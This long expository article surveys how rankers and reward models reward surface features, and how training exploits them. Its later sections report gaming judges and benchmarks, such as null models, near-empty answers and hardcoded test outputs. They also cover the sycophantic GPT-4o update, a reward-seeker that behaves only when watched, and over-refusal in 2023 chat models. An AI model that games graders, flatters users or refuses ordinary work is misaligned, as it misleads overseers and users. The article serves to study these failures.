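Ben Basat and colleagues compare ranking rules by their price of anarchy, which is the best possible total benefit divided by the total in the worst stable outcome, where no publisher gains by changing topic. If publishers differ in how well they write about each topic, always ranking the best page first can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 2. For two publishers, a coin-toss rule keeps it to at most 1.683. Randomness can also help when a page may cover two topics, because occasionally ranking a mixed page above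 a specialized one encourages publishers to cover more.

The usual principle does have advantages. If two publishers write equally well about everything and each page covers one topic, it guarantees a ratio of at most 1.5, and no other rule can guarantee less. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz prove in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* that, in their model, authors who keep making improvements under this principle eventually reach a stable state. But *Competitive Retrieval* shows that a stable state may not exist when authors want one document to rank for several queries.

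In the model of Ben Basat and colleagues, nobody cheats. The engine knows exactly how good each page is, users look only at the first result, and a publisher benefits exactly as much as its readers do. The score therefore stays accurate, and all the harm comes from useful pages that never get written. Real engines face this problem as well as spam, but the proof does not show how large the problem is on the web.

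### Twenty rounds of rewriting for a language model

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a winning style predicts quality, which neither the students' competition nor the proof did. It used a simulation in which a language model did the ranking. The ranker never changed, much like a reward model that stays fixed during training.

They used six domains: retail, video games, books, web, news and debate. Each had 20 queries with 5 to 10 candidate documents per query. Every round had three main steps:

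1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times, in different starting orders, and the simulation averaged the ranks.
2. A simple classifier learned to tell the top 10% of documents in the domain from the rest, using 25 features such as length, headings, bold text and citations. The five most predictive features, at their average values among the winners, became the winning profile.
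3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to bring them closer to that profile. Its instructions were to keep the facts and invent nothing.

A third company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the documents every five rounds for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gao and colleagues then calculated

ρ = Spearman(−distance from the winning profile, judged quality)

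Spearman's correlation (ρ) compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. A high ρ here would mean that documents resembling the winners also tend to be better. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Domain | Quality, start → end | ρ, start → end | Change in ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 3.514 → 3.621 | 0.110 → 0.063 | −0.047 |
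| Video games | 2.270 → 2.226 | 0.129 → 0.062 | −0.067 |
| Books | 3.018 → 2.838 | 0.022 → 0.004 | −0.018 |
| Web | 2.913 → 2.833 | 0.202 → 0.095 | −0.107 |
| News | 2.195 → 2.190 | 0.164 → 0.060 | −0.104 |
| Debate | 3.032 → 3.029 | 0.104 → 0.039 | −0.065 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, but quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debate, and fell in the other three domains, most clearly in books. News is close to the case where everyone copies the headings. Its documents were about as good as before, but resemblance to a winner was a much weaker sign of quality. In retail, the documents improved while the signal got worse.

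The 25 features became better at identifying the winners in every domain, while the winning style became less informative about quality. The documents' average similarity barely changed, rising by at most 0.014 in five domains and falling slightly in retail.

These are small effects on correlations that were already weak. In books, ρ started at 0.022, so there was almost no correlation to lose. Averaged over the six domains, ρ fell from 0.122 to 0.068 in the first five rounds, then only to 0.054 by the end. The decline was also uneven, and in news ρ was higher after 15 rounds than at the start before dropping sharply by round 20.

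To test whether rewriting alone could have caused the decline, Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets instead of the winning profile. ρ changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that chasing the ranking caused most of the decline, although in news the decline with random targets was still about a third as large. The debate comparison is weak because ρ started at only 0.009 in the random version and had little room to fall.

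In another control, nobody rewrote the documents while the ranking continued. Similarity between documents stayed constant in both domains tested, retail and debate. The published results for this control don't include ρ, so the control shows only that ranking by itself does not change the documents.

Chance may also matter more than the six matching declines suggest. In an extra debate run with a slightly different rule for who rewrites, ρ was 0.050 before any rewriting, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment. That gap is nearly as large as the main experiment's decline in debate.

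The quality scores seem reasonable but imperfect. Three people rated 60 of the documents, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58. A separate check found invented content in 3.4% of 3,472 rewrites. The problem did not grow over time, so accumulating errors probably don't explain the results.

Gao and colleagues list several other limits. Their simulated authors get unusually clear information about what wins, react only to the current round and ignore each other's plans. Real engines also retrieve pages, personalize results and update their rankers. The simulation used only one model for each role, and features outside the 25 could affect both ranking and quality. The study doesn't show what would happen after round 20.

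The experiment also doesn't isolate a query-independent score. One of the 25 features measures a document's similarity to the query, and another measures how different it is from others competing for the same query. The other 23 don't depend on the query, and all the authors in a domain copy the same profile whatever their query. In that respect the profile works like a static score. But the language model reads the query and the documents together, and Gao and colleagues did not test how much its ranking would change with a different query.

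## How much of a reward model's score ignores the prompt?

Researchers have deleted the prompt or replaced it with a wrong one to test how much a reward model's scores depend on it. Their results range from the prompt hardly mattering to it mattering more than anything else. Much of the disagreement comes from some researchers measuring a single response's score while others measure the gap between two responses' scores.

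### How a model can learn without the prompt

A reward model's loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so any feature that separates chosen responses from rejected ones can lower it, even if the feature has nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose judges chose the longer response in 80% of the pairs. A model that scores responses only by length can score the longer one higher by log 4 (about 1.39), which gives it a predicted 80% chance of being chosen. The model's average loss is then 0.500, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

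A large model could do even better without reading the prompts. Mao and colleagues point out that training examples typically contain different pairs of responses because so many responses are possible. If the same two responses never appear in the opposite order under another prompt, the data never contradict a model that scores responses alone. Search engines have an advantage here because judges can rate the same page for many queries.

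Learning a shortcut also slows down other learning. A pair's effect on training is proportional to 1 − σ(Δr), where Δr is the chosen response's lead in score over the rejected one. This factor is 0.5 when the lead is 0 and 0.018 when it is 4. If the chosen response already leads by 4 because of its length, the model learns almost nothing from the pair about why that response suited the prompt.

### Ways to test it

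| Test | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the prompt | Whether the ranking of responses survives | The response may give the prompt away |
| Attach a wrong prompt | Whether the model notices the mismatch | All responses may lose the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged |
| Attach one generic prompt, such as "Please respond." | Which responses score well when the prompt carries no information | The model may react oddly to a prompt unlike its training data |
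| Average over many prompts | An estimate of g(y) | The choice of prompts matters, and a few extreme scores can dominate |
| Regress the score on features such as length | How much of the score a named feature accounts for | It misses features nobody measured, and a feature may accompany real quality |

Mao and colleagues give an extreme example of how average scores can mislead. One response scores 1,000,000 on one of 1,000 prompts and 0 on the rest. Another scores 0 on that prompt and 1 on the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second scores higher on 999 of the 1,000 prompts.

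Tests with wrong prompts need a different kind of care, as these invented scores show.

| Prompt attached | Response A | Response B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A wrong one | −4 | −5 | 1 |

Swapping in the wrong prompt lowers each response's score by ten points, so the scores depend heavily on the prompt, but the gap between the scores stays the same. Only the gap matters in training, because a policy's responses to a prompt are compared only with each other.

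### Taking the question away

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. The models learned from solutions labeled right or wrong, rather than from preferences, and estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

With the smallest of the four models, removing the question changed the scores less than removing half of the solution did. Removing the question also changed the ranking of candidate solutions the least. Pairing solutions with other questions changed the scores more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them even more, especially on grade-school problems.

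Xu and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Reward model | No selection | Best-of-N | Question removed | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B (N = 16) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B (N = 16) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions (N = 8) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
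| Llama 8B, scores each step (N = 8) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(For Skywork 7B with shuffled questions, the paper prints 64.7, but its four benchmark scores average 64.5.)

Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that people overstate the role of the question. But shuffling the questions did much more harm than removing them. With the wrong questions, the two Llama reward models picked worse solutions than no selection would have given. These two models must have been using the question, because a wrong one did more harm than a missing one.

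A more likely explanation is that a solution usually repeats the question's numbers and makes clear what the question asked, so the model can score the solution without the question but uses the question when given it. An arithmetic mistake is also a mistake whatever the question was. Advice or a poem may reveal less about the request, so these results may not extend to reward models trained on preferences.

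### Estimating the prompt-free part

Mao and colleagues instead looked at the gaps between the scores of paired responses. In their swap test, the gaps stayed centered near their original values. But the test used only one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and two datasets from its own training, so the model may have partly memorized which responses were better. The gaps for individual pairs could also have changed a lot while the center stayed about the same.

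They measure the prompt-free gap Δg for a single pair without a second reward model by solving the equation given earlier, in which the average of σ(Δr(x) − Δg) over prompts must equal ½. The average falls steadily as Δg rises, so a binary search can find the answer. The search tries the middle of the possible range, then repeats in the upper half if the average is above ½ or the lower half if it is below.

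The difficult part is weighting each prompt by how likely it was to produce the two responses. Researchers who have the model that generated the responses can compute these likelihoods from its word probabilities. When that model is unavailable, Mao and colleagues give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts.

That weight can determine the result. Suppose the gap between two responses is 4 under their own prompt and 0 under nine others.

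| Weight p of the pair's own prompt | Prompt-free gap Δg |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |

With p = 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free, even though it disappears under every other prompt. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. On datasets where they have to choose p, the size of the prompt-free part therefore depends partly on the value they choose.

At each step, the method uses the estimates to pick training pairs in which the chosen response's prompt-free score is lower than the rejected one's or only slightly higher. It puts the other pairs back for later, a limited number of times. To separate small leads from large ones, it sorts the current batch into two clusters and smooths the boundary between them over recent steps. When the rejected response scores higher without the prompt, the model can get the pair right only by using the prompt or weakening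 its bias, and either change improves it.

To test whether the estimates pick up a known bias, Mao and colleagues built two artificial datasets from SHP, a collection of human preferences from Reddit. They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters on them.

In one dataset, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free gap quickly rose for those pairs and fell for the other 20%, as expected if the gap measures a preference for length. With the new method, the gaps stayed much closer to zero.

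The other dataset added reversed copies of some pairs. Each copy marked the rejected response as better and added a request to the prompt, for a response as short as possible if the originally chosen one was longer, and as long as possible if it wasn't. A model that scores responses without considering the prompt can't get both versions right. A reward model trained the ordinary way on this mixture scored 46.4% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better response, compared with 52.0% when trained without the copies. The new method recovered most of the loss.

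The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. RRM is a rival method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Training data and model | Ordinary | RRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased SHP, Llama 1B | 50.6% | – | 55.8% |
| SHP with reversed copies, Llama 1B | 46.4% | – | 51.6% |
| 300,000 public pairs, Llama 8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| 300,000 public pairs, Mistral 7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |

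The method also helped when a reward model trained on SHP chose the best of 32 responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses with those of a fixed baseline model, the win rate rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. The length-corrected win rate rose much more, from 35.8% to 44.7%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 9.3 points to 3.6, which suggests that length contributed less to the wins.

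These improvements are large but are indirect evidence about the prompt. Pairs with a small prompt-free lead may also be harder, and training on harder pairs might help for other reasons. The estimate also assumes an additive split. It would be wrong if length multiplied the rest of the reward instead of adding to it, so Mao and colleagues do not use the prompt-related part as a score. When they simulated that case, most pairs with a shorter chosen response still got a lower estimate, so the method could still find them.

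### Five surface features

A reward model may favor long responses because they often contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separates a feature such as length from the quality that tends to come with it by comparing versions of the same response. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites helps cancel out other effects of rewriting.

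One study tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, using 100 pairs of responses for each. Three people judged each pair. The four reward models disagreed with the majority's choice in 39.4% of cases on average, and more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

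Lists were the exception. The models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists about as strongly, so a strong preference for a surface feature is not always a mistake.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, judges chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. They chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers argue that reward models amplify such small imbalances. When they retrained the models with extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature, the models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, although it rose slightly for lists and sycophancy.

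Some of the amplification may come from the counting method, which records only which response scores higher, not by how much. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18, but if two responses are otherwise equal, a model that has learned this gap perfectly will score the one with jargon higher every time. These percentages therefore measure how consistent a preference is more than how strong it is. Best-of-N selection also ignores the size of the gap.

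The experiment doesn't show that the preferences are independent of the prompt, because it didn't test the same responses with other prompts. Sycophancy clearly depends partly on the prompt. A policy can praise an "insightful question" under any prompt, but it needs information about the user's views to agree with them. Three LLM judges in the same study chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

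### How much a wrong prompt costs

Reward models usually score a response lower when it is paired with the wrong prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found in *Poolwise* (2026). They scored each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. On HelpSteer, a dataset with four human-rated responses per prompt, six reward models scored 88% to 99% of responses highest with the correct prompt, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

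They also fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the response, the prompt and whether the two belonged together. The match between a response and its own prompt was the largest term, at 4 to 18 times the response effect. Swapping one wrong prompt for another moved a response's score about as much as changing the response did. The paper reports this in a single sentence and doesn't give the unit. If the ratio compares variances, the match effect would be only about 2 to 4 times the response effect in points.

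This doesn't contradict the swap test of Mao and colleagues, because a mismatch that lowers two responses' scores by the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also studied gaps, measuring how much a response's score rose as people rated it higher relative to the other responses to its prompt. The slopes in the table give the rise in reward, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of human rating.

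| Reward model | Score lost with a wrong prompt (standard deviations) | Slope, right prompt | Slope, wrong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM-8B | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Given the right prompt, all six models tended to prefer the responses that people rated higher. This tendency was much weaker with a wrong prompt, and three models tended to prefer the worse responses, perhaps because better responses are more specific to their own prompt and so fit a wrong one especially badly. The models' ability to recognize good responses therefore depends heavily on the prompt. But the gaps between responses' scores may not have shrunk, because a model could still strongly favor one response under a wrong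 prompt for reasons that people don't care about, such as its format.

Length explained little of the difference between responses to the same prompt. It accounted for at most 12% of the variance in any of the six models' scores on HelpSteer.

*Poolwise* is mainly about a task where the prompt term h(x) doesn't cancel. Developers sometimes score a large pool of responses to many prompts and keep the best 30% as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This can't change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. So h(x) contains useful information about quality, even though training on preference pairs never uses it.

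### Why a small part can still decide

Suppose answering the right question is worth 10 points, accuracy varies between responses with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a list adds 0.2 points on any prompt. If we pair prompts and responses at random, whether a response fits its prompt explains nearly all the variation in scores. But a competent policy seldom answers the wrong question, so nearly all its responses to a prompt get the 10 points. Those points cancel when we compare the responses, just as h(x) does. Only accuracy and the list then affect their ranking, much as a static score can determine the ranking of pages that all match a query.

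In this example, a response with a list outscores one without it only about 56% of the time, because differences in accuracy usually affect the score more. Over 1,000 prompts, those differences largely average out, and the average advantage of 0.2 is more than four times its standard error, so training has a clear signal. Writing lists raises the score on every prompt, while getting more answers right often takes different knowledge for each one. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a list by exp(2), or about 7.4, on every prompt.

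Measurements on existing responses can also fail to show how a feature affects the reward outside the range of the data. Half of the HelpSteer responses are no longer than about 60 words, and a policy can easily write 600. If each doubling of length added 0.3 points, a 600-word response would score about one point higher than a 60-word one. But the reward might also level off or fall well before 600 words, and we can't find out by testing 60-word responses.

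## How does training exploit features that pay on every prompt?

Training can exploit a reward that favors length because the policy sometimes writes longer responses and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Longer responses then become more common on other prompts too, so the next batch contains more of them to reinforce.

### Why shared habits grow first

Imagine a policy with one adjustable number that sets the probability p of using a list, whatever the prompt. It also has a separate number for each of 1,000 kinds of question, which sets the probability of giving a better answer to that kind. A list adds 0.2 to the reward and a better answer adds 2. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, each step changes these numbers in proportion to

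list habit: p(1 − p) · 0.2

one kind of question: p(1 − p) · 2/1,000

The second line divides by 1,000 because only one prompt in 1,000 is of that kind. A better answer adds ten times as much reward as a list, but training pushes 100 times as hard toward lists. With a learning rate of 1, lists go from 10% to 90% of responses in about 130 steps, while a better answer to one kind of question takes about 13,000 steps to spread as far. Early in training, lists contribute ten times as much to the rise in average reward as all 1,000 better answers combined.

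With unlimited training the order would reverse, because the better answer has a much larger advantage at the KL optimum, but real runs stop long before that.

A simplified model with a separate number for each kind of question exaggerates the advantage of features that are rewarded on every prompt. In a neural network, training also reinforces general skills, such as checking arithmetic, across many prompts. Common optimizers narrow the gap further by taking relatively larger steps on weights that rarely get a signal. But habits have another advantage because the policy already has them. A policy that uses lists in one response out of ten gives the algorithm plenty of lists to reinforce, while it may never produce a correct answer to a hard question.

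Some indirect evidence suggests that training makes simple, widely shared changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) broke down the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's weights. The largest component alone recovered more than 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. However, they studied reasoning rather than format, and one component can still affect some prompts much more than others.

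The algorithm can also magnify small advantages. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The original version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight responses are equally accurate, but four contain lists and score 0.2 higher. After the division, those four get +1 and the others get −1, and the results would be the same if a list added only 0.002. If accuracy varied a lot within the group, the list would make much less difference. So style has the most influence on prompts where the policy's answers are all about equally good or bad.

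### Early measurements

The standard experiment on reward hacking comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. It labeled pairs of responses, smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers optimized policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score roughly followed

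best-of-N: d · (a − c · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − c · log d)

where a measures how fast quality improves at first and c how fast the improvement wears off. The values differ between the two methods. If a = 1 and c = 0.25, for example, best-of-N does best at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe.

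Lambert describes a similar test by Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

Both experiments could miss a bias that the two reward models share, because the gap between their scores only reveals errors made by one of them. If the judges who labeled both halves of the data liked long answers, both models would probably reward length, and their scores would rise together as the policy became wordier.

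In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues (not the Google engineer Singhal) trained policies in three settings and compared the rewards of responses of similar length before and after training. These rewards rose much less than rewards overall, so most of the increase came from writing longer responses. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the starting models. However, they measured that improvement using a language model to simulate human preferences, and it may also have been biased toward long answers.

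These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023. Developers now often correct for length, as *Rufus-Air* does with its penalty, but a length penalty doesn't correct for lists or bold text.

### Best-of-N, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N doesn't change the policy's weights. It draws N responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can make any response at most N times as likely. Its KL distance from the policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16. Suppose 10% of responses contain a list, a list adds 0.2 to the score, and the other differences in score have a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 then contains a list about 14% of the time. If the responses would otherwise score the same, it contains one 81% of the time.

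Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the weights, but it trains on pairs of responses without a reinforcement learning loop. For each pair it minimizes

−log σ(β · [log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

which makes the preferred response y_w more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected response y_l. The pairs may come from people or from a reward model. A common recipe samples five responses, scores them with a reward model and pairs the best with the worst. This strengthens a small bias. In the example above, a list wins about 56% of random pairs where only one response has it, but about 61% of such pairs made from the best and worst of five.

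Ordinary (offline) DPO trains on one fixed set of pairs, while online methods such as reinforcement learning and iterative DPO keep collecting new responses from the policy as it changes. If the policy starts to use nested lists, the reward model then scores responses that contain them. With β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum in this example uses lists in 45% of responses, compared with 14% for best-of-16 sampling.

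Reinforcement learning can also reach responses that the starting model would almost never have written. Lambert notes that PPO, an older and still common algorithm, typically moves much further from that model in KL distance than best-of-N does. In one of his examples, it can learn to repeat rare tokens (words or parts of words) that raise the score because of quirks in the reward model.

A KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the model it started from, but it is less clear whether it helps in any other way. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces the damage at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. Leo Gao and his co-authors found no measurable reduction. In their runs, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

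### Biasing a reward model with a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced two format biases, toward bold text and toward lists, from the preference data through the reward model to the policy. They started with at most 71,600 pairs of responses to public prompts and deleted every sample that contained either format. Then they added a few pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the rejected one was the same response without it.

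To test each reward model, they used 200 pairs that differed only in the format. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers list | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | – |

The smallest dose was about 100 pairs or fewer. So few were probably enough because the two responses in each added pair differ only in format, so the reward model can only get the pair right by rewarding the format. The deletions had also left no examples where a list lost. A developer with ordinary data might need more biased pairs to get the same effect.

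But ordinary data also contain much larger imbalances. In about 50,000 votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site, 39% of the preferred responses had lists, compared with 32% of the rejected ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, 43% of the preferred responses had bold text, compared with 17% of the rejected ones. Some of these differences may reflect quality, because a model that formats well may also answer well.

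Like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the percentages in the table show how often a format wins, not how large the reward gap is.

Zhang and colleagues next trained policies against these reward models. A Llama 3 chat model that already used a lot of bold text and lists used even more of both after offline DPO, even when the reward model's preference data contained no bold or list examples. The added pairs increased the shift toward the format they favored.

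The online comparison used a different starting model, with milder biases, and gave each method 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO, run in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, was as biased after one round as offline DPO was after all 60,000, and the next two rounds added more bias. PPO also ended up more biased than offline DPO. Best-of-N selection exploited the biases as well.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, saying that online methods keep finding new ways to satisfy the reward model. The training settings may also have contributed. Iterative DPO replaced its reference model after every round, so the KL penalty in each later round measured distance from an already biased policy. If each round multiplied the odds of a list by 7.4, three rounds would multiply them by about 400. PPO started with a KL weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The experiment therefore shows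 that these typical online setups amplify format bias more, but not how much of the difference comes from using fresh responses.

It also measured how often the formats appeared, not how much worse the answers became, and a policy could add bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer. Zhang and colleagues do give individual examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to prefer the response with worse content.

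### Answers that ignore the question

If a score depended only on the response, the best policy would give every prompt the same high-scoring response. A similar strategy has worked on automatic benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that returns the same irrelevant text for every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, it got a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, higher than any real model on the leaderboard at the time.

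Zheng and colleagues designed that text to mislead the judge. A policy in training would have to produce something similar by chance before an algorithm could reinforce it, which is unlikely for a long and peculiar text but much more likely for a very short one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges, asked whether an answer matched a reference solution, sometimes accepted answers with almost no content. The researchers noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy began to answer every question this way.

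Stock refusals are a milder case. The same few sentences can answer thousands of prompts, but whether a model refuses still depends partly on the prompt. Lambert describes chat models from 2023, including Llama 2, that refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a computer, where a word like "kill" triggered the refusal. Lambert attributes this to the developers' guidelines for the training data, which determined how the models balanced safety against usefulness, rather than to RLHF itself.

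A simple equation shows how a useless answer can take over a run that seems healthy. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) asks whether errors by a verifier, the program or judge that checks answers, only slow training down or can change where it ends up. It groups responses into recurring types that compete as species do under natural selection. In its basic form, such a model is

change in p_i = p_i · (r_i − r̄)

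where p_i is the share of responses of type i, r_i is how often the verifier accepts that type, and r̄ is the average acceptance rate.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers, 20% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of near-empty ones. At the start, 49% of responses are correct, 50.9% are ordinary wrong answers and 0.1% are near-empty. After 10 units of time, more than 99% are correct. But near-empty answers keep gaining slowly, because the verifier accepts them slightly more often than correct ones. They overtake correct answers after about 124 units, and by 200 they make up 98% of responses. Without near-empty answers, the same verifier would only slow training, even though it accepts one wrong answer in five.

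The judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current judges. Zhao and colleagues also trained a judge on near-empty answers labeled as wrong, and it then accepted almost none of the near-empty answers they tested. But training against known tricks may not help with undiscovered ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote. Lambert reports that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called this "incredibly powerful".

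OpenAI explained the following week that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users had produced good results. Some expert testers had felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy.

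This was a failure of mixing. Suppose the main reward deducts 0.3 for a flattering tone and users' ratings add 0.5. (OpenAI has not published the real figures.)

| Weight of main reward | Weight of user ratings | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.02 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from the main reward to the user ratings turns a small deduction for flattery into a small bonus. Neither signal has become less accurate, and the user ratings may contain information that the main reward lacks. But the model can flatter the user on any prompt, so every batch now trains it to flatter more.

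Agreeing with the user, unlike using a flattering tone, requires a response specific to the prompt. "You're right that the Earth is flat" would score badly on nearly every prompt, so its g(y) would be low. But a policy can learn the rule "agree with the user" once and apply it everywhere. Training on different prompts therefore reinforces this rule, as it does a habit of writing lists, even though the responses have little in common.

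### Strategies that work across environments

Researchers on AI motivation sometimes call such a rule a cognitive pattern. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) follows earlier work in defining this as a computation inside the AI that influences what the AI does. Unlike a surface feature, which a program can count in the text of a response, a cognitive pattern is part of how the model arrives at the response, and the same pattern can lead to bullet points on one prompt and a single number on another.

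Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training pipelines. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An environment is a type of task together with its way of scoring answers.

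The reason is similar to the division by 1,000 in the list example. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 training attempts. With 10 environments, each gets 10,000 attempts, which may be enough for the model to learn tricks that work only in that environment. With 1,000 environments, each gets 100. But the model can practice a strategy that works in every environment on all 100,000 attempts, however many environments there are.

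*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses a toy model to show this for reward-seeking. The model divides a policy's attempts into those that reason about how to get a high reward and those that just do the task. Whichever kind gets more reward becomes more common, and each kind improves with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts better and the direct approach doesn't improve too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. With many environments, practice in one also helps in the others. If reward-seeking transfers at least as well as the direct skills and is more effective on average, training on enough different environments makes it dominate even when it starts very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes, roughly following a power law.

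The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, its model assumes that getting better at doing the task directly doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at all. Readers also objected that the model leaves out the drawbacks of thinking about reward, and that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, carries over between environments, so good transfer doesn't single out reward-seeking. The second objection matters for surface features too. Varied training should strengthen anything that raises reward in nearly every environment, whether careful checking or a confident tone, and weaken habits that raise reward in a few environments but lower it in the rest.

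Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes a model that could pass a programming task's tests by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. If it holds back because it expects the grader to notice, it is seeking reward but not hacking it. A simulated boat that drives in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A policy can likewise acquire a habit of writing lists without any concept of a grader.

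A developer can find a model's list habit by counting lists. A competent reward-seeker can be harder to detect because it may behave exactly as intended while it expects someone to check its work. Meinke, who co-wrote the Apollo Research framework, warns that it could misbehave when it expects no grader or a weak one.

Researchers disagree about how common reward-seeking already is. Meinke writes that models have become "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement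 learning, and did not find the effect. The replication was a course project on a single model, and Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be right.

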